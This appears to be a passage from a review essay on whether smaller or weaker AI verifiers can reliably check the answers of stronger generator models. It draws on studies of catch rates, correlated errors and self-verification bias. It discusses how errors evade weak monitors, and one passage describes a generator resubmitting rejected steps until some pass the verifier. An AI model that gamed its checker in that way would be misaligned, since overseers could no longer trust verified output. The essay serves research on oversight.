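Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, worked out how many examples this takes in an idealised case. Suppose that developers have a set H of candidate verifiers, at least one of them perfect, and pick any candidate that makes no mistakes on m labelled solutions. A candidate that errs on a share ε of solutions passes this test with probability (1 − ε)^m at most. The chance that any such candidate passes is therefore no more than |H| · (1 − ε)^m, where |H| is the number of candidates. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

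m = (1/ε) · [ln |H| + ln(1/δ)]

With a million candidates, 369 examples give a 99% chance of picking a verifier with an error rate below 5%. With a trillion candidates, the number rises only to 645.

The result favours small verifiers because the formula does not include the difficulty of the problems or the strength of the generator. But the result assumes that one candidate verifier is perfect, and whether a small model can come close to that is disputed. The formula also gives no useful number for a network like DeBERTa, which has so many possible settings that the required number of examples would be impractically large.

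### The cost of checking every answer

In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured how much computation a small verifier adds to that of a larger generator. The generator had 32 billion parameters and wrote 32 solutions to each problem in AIME 2025. The verifier was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that output a score for each solution. Scoring all 32 took 2% of the computation needed to write them. A generative verifier with 32 billion parameters took over 50% more computation than the generator, because it wrote out long reasoning about each solution. The small verifier read each solution only once, without the generator's preliminary reasoning.

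The generator solved 51.9% of the problems with a single answer. Best-of-N raised this to 60.8%, but a majority vote reached 66.6%. Weighting the votes by the verifier's scores gave 68.8%, a worthwhile gain of 2.2 points over the majority vote for 2% more computation. As with DiVeRSe, the small verifier was most useful when combined with a vote.

### The first trained maths verifiers

The view that a small verifier is enough owes much to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). They created GSM8K by commissioning people to write 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and used about 7,500 of them for training.

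Cobbe and colleagues used versions of GPT-3 with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a generator on the training problems, stopping after two passes through the data because more training made its solutions less varied. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution by its final answer and trained a verifier on the labelled solutions. The verifier was another GPT-3 model, usually the same size as the generator, and it gave a score after every token. For each test problem, the system used best-of-N to choose among 100 new solutions.

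With 6 billion parameters in each model, this system slightly outperformed a single answer from the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues describe the gain as roughly equal to a 30-fold increase in model size. But the system used more computation to answer each question. The computation needed to write a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so writing 100 solutions with the smaller model takes more than three times as much computation as writing one with the larger model, even before scoring.

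Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that the verifier often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" to tell apart a given generator's solutions instead of checking them thoroughly. They also found that verifiers did slightly better when they started as copies of the generator. They attributed this to the verifier having a better model of how its generator writes.

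A simpler explanation for the large generator's success is that it produces more correct solutions among its 100 attempts, so even crude selection will often find one. Final accuracy alone can't show how many of the generator's errors the small verifier would have accepted.

Other results suggest that the heuristics had limits. Verifiers did not help when they were trained on few problems, and larger verifiers needed fewer problems than smaller ones to become useful. As the 6-billion-parameter generator wrote more solutions, accuracy rose up to 400 solutions and then fell, probably because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that fooled the verifier. Even a 175-billion-parameter verifier accepted a solution that subtracted $400 from the price of a diamond jewel instead of a gold one.

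### When the larger verifier mattered more

Two years later, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *TinyGSM*, compared sizes again with much smaller models and got the opposite result. For generators, they fine-tuned Phi-1.5 models of 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 12.3 million maths problems with solutions in Python code, all written by GPT-3.5. To train each verifier, they sampled 48 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and labelled each one by whether its final answer was correct. The verifiers then chose among 48 solutions to each test problem. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

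| Generator | Single answer, no verifier | 125M verifier | 350M verifier | 1.3B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 63.1 | 68.9 | 67.3 | 76.1 |
| 350M | 65.9 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 79.2 |
| 1.3B | 68.2 | 71.7 | 78.3 | 81.5 |

The smallest generator with the largest verifier solved 76.1% of the problems, while the largest generator with the smallest verifier solved 71.7%. This surprised the researchers, who had expected checking to be easier than generating.

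The training data probably explain much of the difference from the 2021 results. After training on 12.3 million practice problems, the smallest generator was only 5.1 points behind the largest, so using a larger generator could help only a little. In the 2021 experiments, the 6-billion-parameter generator solved only about 21% of problems when it gave one answer to each, and the 175-billion-parameter generator did far better.

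The higher base accuracy also made selection more important. When the 1.3-billion-parameter generator wrote 32 solutions to each problem, at least one was correct for 94% of the problems. Most of the remaining failures therefore happened because the verifier, which selects the final answer, chose a wrong solution when a correct one was available.

The size ranges also differed, with the largest verifier in the 2023 experiments less than a quarter of the size of the smallest in 2021. Extra parameters may help a great deal up to a few billion and much less after that. *LongR* (2026) found this pattern when it used verifiers to supply training rewards for an 8-billion-parameter model. Replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter verifier with one of 4 billion raised the model's overall score from 34.6 to 36.2, while going up to 32 billion added only another 0.6. However, those verifiers estimated how much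 information the model had gained from a long text rather than judging answers.

The two comparisons therefore don't conflict. Each shows where extra parameters raised final accuracy the most, which depends on whether the generator or the verifier is limiting it. In both, a small verifier improved the results of a larger generator.

The table suggests, however, that a small verifier may help less when the generator is large. The largest verifier added about 13 points to the single-answer accuracy of every generator, while the smallest added 5.8 points for the smallest generator but only 3.5 for the largest. The gap between 5.8 and 3.5 could be noise, since the figures in the table do not rise consistently with size. The advantage of a large verifier was also smaller on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, where the same two mixed pairings scored 74.1% and 72.2%.

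*Math-Shepherd* (2023), which trained verifiers to score each step of a solution, reports results less favourable to small verifiers. With a 70-billion-parameter generator, a 7-billion-parameter verifier did worse than a majority vote. A larger verifier greatly improved the results of a small generator. A majority vote is harder to beat than a single answer, so the small verifier's loss to it doesn't contradict the finding that a small verifier can help.

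A small verifier's training can matter as much as its size. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) used Qwen3-8B to generate solutions to maths problems that it solved less than 20% of the time. A verifier criticised each solution and Qwen3-8B revised it, for up to 20 rounds. Without special training, verifiers with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters did no better than Qwen3-8B checking its own work. Wu and Raghunathan then trained each verifier to imitate the criticism it wrote when it could see a reference solution. After this training, the system solved 26.4% of the problems with the 4-billion-parameter verifier and 27.4% with an 8-billion-parameter one. This is good evidence that a smaller verifier can be enough, although the test is fairly mild because the smaller verifier was still half the size of the generator.

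### A verifier with 1,024 parameters

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case of a small verifier in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. They trained a small language model, the generator, to write strings of correctly matched round and square brackets, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". The generator performed perfectly on typical strings but sometimes failed when it had to complete a string with unusually many square brackets.

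Botta and colleagues collected 441 strings in which the model had made an error and 441 correct strings of similar lengths. They trained a verifier on 792 of the strings and tested it on the other 90. The verifier's only parameters were a 512-by-2 matrix. It averaged 93% accuracy over ten repetitions, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The verifier then checked the generator's output as it was being written. Whenever the verifier detected an error, the system erased the last few brackets and tried again. On 10,000 new prompts with many square brackets, this reduced the number of faulty strings from 240 to about 179, a drop of only about a quarter despite the verifier's high accuracy in the test.

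The matrix's small size is also less impressive than it seems, because its input was the generator's last-layer representation of the string, a list of 512 numbers, rather than the brackets themselves. The generator had already done most of the processing, and the matrix only had to detect signs of an error in the result. The matrix is comparable to the output head that developers add to DeBERTa, except that DeBERTa has to compute its own representation of the text. The experiment shows that a generator's internal activations can reveal its errors in a very simple form, but not that a small model could detect those errors from the text alone.

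The same design worked on a simple programming task. Botta and colleagues had CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, write tests for a basic Python function, and used verifiers that read its internal activations to check them. A single-layer verifier detected errors with 96% accuracy, and verifiers with up to eight layers reached only 97%. With the single-layer verifier, 71.4% of the requested tests were correct and distinct, compared with 66.0% without it. A program that checked the tests perfectly reached 71.9%, so a better verifier could have added almost nothing on this task.

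### When the generator changes

The main weakness of the view is that heuristics learned from one generator's errors may fail on another's. Liu, Bubeck and colleagues saw signs of this risk when they tracked their verifier's score through each step of a solution. One problem was to find how far a car can go on a full 12-gallon tank if it travels 100 miles on 4 gallons. One solution correctly reached 300 miles by working out the distance for the remaining 8 gallons and adding the first 100 miles. The verifier's final score was right, but its scores along the way made little sense. The researchers took this as a sign that it relied on patterns in the generator's writing that might not hold elsewhere.

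Their verifiers nevertheless transferred well between closely related generators. A 350-million-parameter verifier trained on solutions by the generator of its own size reached 78.1% when it chose among the largest generator's solutions, compared with 78.3% for a verifier of the same size trained on the largest generator's solutions. But the two generators had the same training data and wrote in the same format, so their errors were probably alike.

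Further training can change a generator enough to make its old verifier less useful. In *Math-Shepherd*, the verifier beat a majority vote on a set of competition problems, 37.3% to 35.1%. After reinforcement learning improved the generator, the same verifier fell behind the vote, 41.1% to 42.3%. The paper attributes this to the verifier no longer being good enough for the stronger generator, although a better generator also makes the vote harder to beat.

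Balcan and colleagues' guarantee has the same limitation, since it covers only solutions from the same source as the training examples. It can fail even if the generator stays the same. If the generator receives the verifier's rejections, it can keep replacing a rejected step until something passes. The solutions that pass are then no longer a random sample of the generator's output, and they may contain the kinds of mistake that the verifier never learned to recognise.

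## The case that a weaker verifier misses a stronger model's errors

A verifier's catch rate depends partly on which errors the generator makes, so it can fall even if the verifier stays the same. The case against weaker verifiers also assumes that a stronger generator no longer makes easy errors, such as wrong sums and self-contradictions, that its remaining errors take skill or knowledge to notice, and that a weaker verifier lacks that skill or knowledge.

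It is easy to confuse the conclusion that a stronger model no longer makes the errors the verifier could catch with the conclusion that the verifier cannot catch the errors that remain. The first needs only the premise about easy errors, and it is harmless. The second follows from the verifier's own limits and applies just as much to the hard errors of a weaker generator. A related claim is that a weaker verifier also rejects correct answers that it cannot follow.

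"Easy" and "hard" errors need a definition that doesn't depend on the verifier. If a hard error is just one that weak verifiers miss, the argument is true by definition. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by looking for "surface-level errors", which they defined as self-contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual mistakes, and missing final answers.

In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to criticise and revise their own solutions, while a verifier decided which solutions needed revision. With GPT-4 as the verifier, the trained models beat the originals by an average of 14.6%. They struggled when the verifier was a fine-tuned version of the same small model. The results show that a weak verifier can limit a system's performance, but the weak verifier here was as large as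 the generator, so the experiment did not test whether a weaker verifier misses a stronger model's errors.

### One verifier and two generators

Suppose a verifier catches 90% of easy errors and 20% of hard ones, and accepts 90% of correct answers. It checks 1,000 answers from generator A and 1,000 from a stronger generator, B.

| Per 1,000 answers | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 900 | 990 |
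| Easy errors | 70 | 1 |
| Hard errors | 30 | 9 |
| Errors caught | 69 | 2.7 |
| Errors missed | 31 | 7.3 |
| Correct answers rejected | 90 | 99 |
| Catch rate | 69% | 27% |
| Precision | 96.3% | 99.2% |
| Share of rejections that are right | 43% | 2.7% |

The verifier catches 69 of A's 100 errors (63 easy and 6 hard) and an average of 2.7 of B's 10 (0.9 easy and 1.8 hard). The catch rate falls only because 90% of B's errors are hard, compared with 30% of A's.

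Someone who relies on the accepted answers is better off with B, since missed errors fall from 31 to 7.3 and precision rises, even though the verifier would appear to have become much worse on a benchmark. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the generator. B is right 99% of the time before verification, so the verifier adds only 0.2 points to its accuracy, compared with 6.3 points for A.

The verifier's rejections, however, become nearly useless. A person who reviews B's rejected answers has to read about 38 of them to find one error. This is mainly because B's errors are so rare that false alarms far outnumber the errors caught. Even if the verifier still caught 69% of B's errors, only 6.5% of its rejections would be right. To bring the share of correct rejections back to 43% without catching more errors than it does now, the verifier would have to accept about 99.6% of correct answers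 instead of 90%.

A lower catch rate does not always mean that the verifier misses more errors. Suppose that A stopped making easy errors but still made its 30 hard ones. The catch rate would fall from 69% to 20%, but the verifier would miss 24 errors instead of 31. If A instead made the same errors as before and the verifier could no longer catch any of the hard ones, the catch rate would fall only to 63%, but the number of missed errors would rise to 37.

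A generator that makes fewer than 31 errors per 1,000 answers cannot leave more missed errors than A does, even if the verifier catches none of them. The risk is greater when people give the stronger model harder questions. If B made 60 hard errors per 1,000 answers on such questions, the same verifier would miss 48.

### Two meanings of a false acceptance rate

"False acceptance rate" could refer to either of two numbers. One is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, which rises from 31% for A to 73% for B. The other is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which falls from 3.7% for A to 0.8% for B.

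Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, defines the two quantities separately and connects them through odds, meaning the number of correct answers for each wrong one. For a single check, the relation is

odds after acceptance = odds before × TPR / (1 − TNR)

A starts with a ratio of 9 correct answers to each wrong one. The verifier multiplies this ratio by 0.9/0.31, or about 2.9, which gives 26. B starts at 99, and the verifier multiplies this by only 0.9/0.73, or about 1.2, which gives 122. Precision is higher for B because its starting ratio is 11 times A's, while the verifier's multiplier is a little less than half as large.

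By the formula, rejecting too many correct answers lowers precision as well as throughput. Han writes that it reduces only throughput if the system keeps generating until an answer passes. But if the verifier accepted 45% of B's correct answers instead of 90%, the odds that an accepted answer is right would fall to 61 to 1. Accepted answers would then be right 98.4% of the time, which is lower than B's accuracy without any checking.

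Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) report a similar contrast between acceptances and warnings in *Trust but Verify*. In their system, the generator defends its answer as a short list of claims, and the verifier questions the weakest claim before it accepts or rejects the answer. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the generator never changed it. They tested several pairs of models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

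When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked Claude Sonnet 4.6, 84.2% of the answers the system reported were correct, as were 52.2% of those it held back. When Gemini Flash-Lite checked the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 97.3% and 90.7%. The reported answers were more reliable with the stronger generator, but only 9% of the answers held back were wrong, compared with 48% for Sonnet.

Sedoc and colleagues attribute the second result to Flash-Lite rejecting correct answers about as often as wrong ones. But their percentages imply that the system held back about 8 of Gemini's 11 wrong answers and 78 of its 187 correct ones. With Sonnet and Haiku, it held back about 22 of 46 wrong answers. Gemini's errors were therefore no more likely to get through, though 11 errors are too few to be sure. The warnings were less useful mainly because Gemini made few errors and Flash-Lite raised many false alarms.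 The two pairs also used different verifiers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generator.

### Strong models still make careless errors

The catch rate falls as it does in the example only if easy errors shrink as a share of the generator's errors, not just in number. Zhou and colleagues found such a decline when they had GPT-4.1-mini look for surface-level errors in 98,782 wrong responses from 15 models. Wrong responses from the more capable models contained these errors less often. The models were GPT-4o and open models with at most 72 billion parameters, all now far behind the best.

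Results for newer models differ. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models, including several released in September 2026, on 75 problems in quantum field theory. They used Claude Opus 5 to sort the wrong answers by cause. Conceptual errors made up 47% of the failures in the weaker half of the models and 23% in the stronger half. Calculation errors made up 19% in the weaker half and 22% in the stronger half. Failures to follow instructions, such as leaving the final answer out of the required box, made up 21% in the weaker half and 32% in the stronger half.

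The number of careless errors still fell sharply. The accuracy figures imply that a typical model in the weaker half made four or five calculation errors on the 75 problems, while a typical model in the stronger half made fewer than one. Conceptual errors fell even faster, from eleven or twelve per model to about one.

But a careless error isn't always easy to notice. In one of the calculation errors, GPT-5.6 Terra overlooked how a field was scaled and got twice the correct value for the square of the Higgs mass. A few lines of code can detect a missing box, but a verifier that knew no quantum field theory would probably miss this error.

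Omissions are common outside physics too. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) sorted about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. Logical errors were the most common, followed by omissions of something the task required, then computation errors. This ranking pools strong and weak models, so it doesn't show how the mix of errors changes with model strength.

Careless errors persist partly because some tasks are long. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) points out that small error rates add up as tasks become more tedious, even if no step becomes harder. If a generator gets each step wrong with probability q, independently of the others, it completes n steps without an error with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. At one error per 1,000 steps, it makes at least one error on about 10% of 100-step tasks and 63% of 1,000-step tasks. A strong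 generator may therefore make as many careless errors on a long task as a weak one does on a short task.

To refute the premise, researchers would have to show that surface-level errors make up at least as large a share of a strong generator's errors as of a weak one's on the same questions. The physics results come close to showing this, but they classify errors by what went wrong rather than by how visible the errors were.

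### Errors that leave no contradiction

Zhou and colleagues also examined individual solutions to see why strong generators' errors were harder to catch. In a typical wrong solution, the strong generator overlooked a case early on and then reasoned consistently from there, so nothing later contradicted the mistake. Solutions from weak generators more often contained contradictions.

*Hard2Verify* describes two faulty steps in olympiad-level proofs that Seed-OSS-36B, a verifier with 36 billion parameters, accepted. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it only for a single input. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 split a problem into cases and left one out. Noticing a missing case requires working out which cases there should be, which is part of solving the problem.

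*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) supports this with a more controlled test. The researchers altered chains of reasoning by removing a premise, adding a contradiction or inserting a made-up statement. The missing premise was the hardest flaw to detect for both the human readers and all the models tested. But these flaws were planted, and a capable model's own omissions may be easier or harder to notice.

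Other errors take much less skill to notice than to avoid. Sedoc and colleagues argue that a verifier can check whether one step follows from the previous one without knowing the answer. This can catch a wrong sign or an invalid inference, but the verifier needs its own knowledge to catch a false fact that the generator states confidently.

Their main evidence is from chemistry, where GPT-5.4-mini accepted only correct answers from the larger GPT-5.4. But it accepted only about 15 of the 93 answers (16%), and 54% of the others were also correct. This means it accepted only about a quarter of the correct answers, so its perfect record may reflect strictness more than an ability to find errors.

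One way to test the premise is to mix a strong generator's wrong answers with its correct ones and give them to readers who cannot solve the problems. If the readers flag the wrong answers much more often than the correct ones, noticing those errors doesn't require the ability to solve the problems.

### Whether a weaker solver is a weaker checker

A verifier that solves fewer problems than the generator may still detect the generator's errors, because solving and checking are less closely linked than the argument requires.

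A model that can solve a problem may still be poor at verifying answers to it. On the easiest maths problems in experiments by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both answered nearly everything correctly, yet their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 10 points. They suggest that a model can find the right answer and still fail to recognise a subtle mistake in another model's reasoning.

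A model does not always need to be able to produce correct answers in order to recognise them. Razin and colleagues proved this for a type of verifier that scores an answer by how much training has raised the model's probability of writing it. The model need only increase the probability of correct answers by a constant factor to score every correct answer above every wrong one by a fixed margin. If the factor is 3 and the model starts with a one in a billion chance of writing a correct answer, it ends with three in a billion, so it can recognise correct answers that it will practically never produce. The theorem shows that such a verifier can exist, but not that a small model will learn to be one from a realistic number of examples.

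Whether a weaker verifier catches a factual error seems to depend on its exposure to the fact in training. In experiments with invented facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models could check facts better than they could produce them, but only within a certain range of exposure. A weaker verifier might therefore recognise that a date is false even if it could not supply the right one, but presumably not if it had hardly encountered the fact in training.

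*Hard2Verify* concludes that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the generators they check. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged the steps of their own proofs, and on most problems they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But this result is easy to achieve. A verifier that accepted every step would already match the share written correctly, and to exceed it, a verifier only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

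The strongest support for the premise comes from questions far beyond the verifier's knowledge. Sedoc and colleagues also had Haiku 4.5 check Sonnet 4.6's answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Only 15.2% of the answers Haiku accepted were correct, compared with 22.3% of those it didn't accept. The verifier's multiplier in the odds formula was about 0.7, so an acceptance was a reason to trust the answer slightly less. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged answers on subjects it partly recognised and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. That is plausible, but a verifier with no relevant knowledge could also accept answers roughly at random, and the 7-point gap may be partly chance.

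A small verifier isn't necessarily weak. On *Hard2Verify*, gpt-oss-20B, which has about 20 billion parameters, beat Claude Sonnet 4 at judging both single steps and whole proofs, although it was worse at finding the first error. Training a small model on one subject may also give it more knowledge of that subject than a larger general model has.

The most direct test would use only problems that the verifier cannot solve. If the verifier caught most of the generator's errors on those problems and still accepted most of the correct answers, the premise would be false. An average over all problems cannot test the premise, because the verifier can solve many of them.

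### When the verifier rejects correct answers

Many verifiers solve the problem themselves and compare answers, even when not told to. If the verifier's own answer is wrong, a correct answer won't match it and will look like a mistake. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers accepted fewer correct answers as problems became harder. In 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections on hard problems, they found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. This is a substantial share, but most of the false rejections remain unexplained.

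The effect can push a verifier's balanced accuracy below 50%, the level expected from guessing. Suppose that a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer. When the generator is also wrong, and both models choose at random between the two wrong options, they agree half of the time, so the verifier catches half of the errors. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 0% and 50%, or 25%. With ten options, the two would agree on a wrong answer only one time in nine, so the verifier would catch 89% of the errors and its balanced accuracy would be 44%, even though it still answered every question wrong. Zhou and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why verifiers scored below 50% on hard logic and science questions with few options.

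On proofs, by contrast, the weakest verifiers in *Hard2Verify* accepted nearly every step, correct or not. Most of those problems had no short final answer to compare, which may explain the difference. A verifier had to find a fault in the text, and one that found none would accept the step. A weaker verifier may therefore reject too many correct answers when it can compare results, and accept too many wrong ones when it can only read the argument.

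## The case that knowledge and independence matter more than size

The third view is that a verifier helps if it makes mistakes on different questions from the generator, or if it knows or is told what to look for. A verifier's size is a rough guide to its strength but doesn't show which errors it will catch. On this view, size matters only indirectly, because larger models usually know more. A small verifier with different training, the right document or precise instructions could therefore catch more errors than a larger one without these advantages.

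### Why equally accurate models can be useless to each other

Two models have correlated errors if they are both wrong on the same question more often than they would be by chance. Suppose a generator and a verifier would each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the questions. If they fail on exactly the same questions, both will be wrong on 20%.

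| | Independent errors: verifier right | Independent errors: verifier wrong | Identical errors: verifier right | Identical errors: verifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator right | 64 | 16 | 80 | 0 |
| Generator wrong | 16 | 4 | 0 | 20 |

Suppose also that the verifier answers each question itself and accepts the generator's answer if the two match. If their errors are independent, the verifier correctly answers 16 of the 20 questions that the generator gets wrong, so it rejects at least those 16 wrong answers. It also rejects 16 of the generator's 80 correct answers. It therefore accepts 64 correct answers and at most 4 wrong ones, for a precision of at least 94%. If the two models make identical mistakes, the verifier accepts all 100 answers and precision stays at 80%.

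Even a weaker verifier could do better than that. If it answered only 60 questions correctly, but its errors were independent of the generator's, it would catch at least 12 of the 20 errors and precision would be at least 86%. But it would also reject 32 of the 80 correct answers.

When a verifier and the model it checks are both wrong, the verifier catches the error only if their answers differ. In the multiple-choice test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them reached only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The paper attributes this to the shared errors, although a vote that includes weaker models could fall behind the best model even without them.

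### Measuring how far errors overlap

Accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure that allows for this, called error consistency. It counts two models as agreeing on a question if both are right or both are wrong:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

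In the example above, chance agreement is 64% + 4% = 68%. Error consistency is therefore 0 for the independent models and 1 for the identical ones.

This measure treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues correct this in their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option and add up the products for the options. The average of these sums over all questions replaces observed agreement in the formula. To calculate chance agreement, they assume that independent models would spread the probability they don't give to the correct option evenly over the wrong ones.

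Suppose two models fail on the same 20 of 100 four-option questions, and each model puts all its probability on one option. CAPA is 1 if they always choose the same wrong option and 0.62 if they pick among the wrong options at random. Error consistency is 1 in both cases.

A low score on either measure can be misleading when one model is much stronger than the other. Suppose that the generator gets 5 of 100 questions wrong and the verifier gets 40 wrong, including all of those 5. Error consistency is only 0.15, because most of the verifier's errors are on questions that the generator gets right. But if the errors were independent, the verifier would correctly answer 3 of the 5 questions that the generator gets wrong, instead of none. For a weaker verifier, the important figure is its accuracy on the questions that the generator gets wrong.

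### Similar judges, and the growing similarity of strong models

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine models judged other models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, without seeing reference answers. The researchers measured similarity and accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

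Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for each model's accuracy. The remaining correlation between similarity and score was 0.60 to 0.65 for judges with up to 27 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for judges with 32 to 72 billion, so similarity seems to influence small judges more. But the scores include every accepted answer, right or wrong, and two models that know the same things will also recognise each other's correct answers. The correlation therefore doesn't show how many extra wrong answers the judges accept because of similarity.

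They then sorted 130 models by accuracy into five groups and measured how similar each model was to others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend in other data. In one of its most striking cases, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

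If leading models' errors have kept growing more alike since 2025, a second leading model is a less independent check than it used to be. A small verifier's errors will resemble a strong generator's less closely, but that alone does not make it a good alternative. The resemblance can be low simply because the small verifier makes many errors of its own. Goel and colleagues also could not show that similarity causes models to judge each other more leniently. Showing that would require a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

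### Using a second model's surprise

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a cheap way to use a second model. The verifier reads the question and the generator's answer in a single pass and writes nothing. For each token of the answer, it computes how probable that token was, given everything before it. The signal combines these probabilities into a measure of surprise:

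surprise = exp(−average log probability of the answer's tokens)

For a single-token answer, the surprise is 2 if the verifier assigned the token a probability of 50%, and 100 if it assigned 1%. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B assigned "1942" a low probability.

Gorbett and Jana tested pairs drawn from seven models of 270 million to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, the verifier's surprise had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the generator's own uncertainty. A generator that is confidently wrong shows little uncertainty, but a second model may not share its mistake.

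They also found that the gap in accuracy between verifier and generator hardly predicted the signal's AUROC on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.12. Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.896 when it checked OLMo-3-7B, a model of the same size from another developer. It reached only 0.841 when it checked Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model from its own family, although the gap in accuracy was twice as large.

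On TriviaQA the gap did matter, with a correlation of 0.63. Pairs with a large gap averaged 0.78, compared with 0.59 for pairs with a small one. GSM8K showed no clear trend (−0.22).

Gorbett and Jana attribute the difference to the tasks. On multiple-choice questions, models from different families make different confident mistakes, so an equally capable model can check the answers. On open trivia questions, the verifier needs a fact that the generator lacks. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much the models' errors overlapped. They also had at most 15 pairs on MMLU, too few for a correlation of 0.12 to rule out a moderate effect.

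Every verifier in the experiment was at least as accurate as its generator, which is the larger problem for anyone who wants to use a small verifier. The closest case to a weaker verifier was Qwen2.5-7B checking Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, where Qwen was only one point more accurate and its AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing. The MMLU results therefore support using a different model of equal accuracy as the verifier, but provide little evidence about using a less accurate one.

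How the researchers drew on the verifier's knowledge also made a large difference, so a verifier that gives poor verdicts may still have the knowledge to give better ones. For pairs with an accuracy gap of more than five points, AUROC on MMLU was 0.75 with the surprise signal but only 0.52 when they asked the verifier directly whether the answer was correct. On GSM8K, AUROC was 0.62 with surprise and 0.90 when the verifier solved the problem and compared answers.

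### Models accept their own mistakes

A model checking its own answers is the extreme case of shared errors. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, studied this case in six open models that answer questions about medical images. All six had roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, so differences in size played little part. On average, each model accepted 71.0% of its own wrong answers.

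That figure could just mean that the models accept almost anything. Jin and colleagues therefore had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written them. Their statistical analysis adjusted for how readily each verifier accepts answers in general and how readily verifiers in general accept each model's errors. All six verifiers were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high as for other models' wrong answers.

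If a verifier accepts half of other models' wrong answers, which is odds of 1 to 1, a ratio of 2.32 means it would accept 70% of its own wrong answers, and a ratio of 8.53 means it would accept about 90%.

A model can repeat a mistake without seeing its earlier answer. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the same model solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time. A second attempt therefore provides little independence if the model, image and question stay the same.

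Using a different model as the reviewer isn't always enough either. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared six set-ups in which one model reviewed a different model's work. The set-ups caught 35% to 58% of factual errors and 9% to 31% of errors that depended on the operational context. Since the reviewer was a different model in all six, its ability evidently mattered too.

### Reasoning errors and missing knowledge

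The deliberation experiments by Sedoc and colleagues show how the verifier's knowledge affects the result. The verifier can challenge the generator for up to 12 rounds, and the system selects only answers that the verifier accepts unchanged. Besides Sonnet and Haiku, they tested two other pairs of models on Humanity's Last Exam. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

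| Generator | Verifier | Selected answers that were correct | Difference from the other answers | Correct answers selected | Wrong answers held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | −7.1 points | 23% | 67% |
| Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | 41.4% | +4.3 points | 69% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | +27.9 points | 68% | 61% |

Sedoc and colleagues attribute the improvement down the table to more capable verifiers. But the generators also improved, and only the last pair combined models from different developers. The table can't show how much of the 27.9 points came from Gemini's knowledge and how much from its independence from GPT-5.5.

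It does show that Haiku's main problem was holding back correct answers. Haiku accepted less than a quarter of them, though it also held back a slightly larger share of wrong answers than Gemini did.

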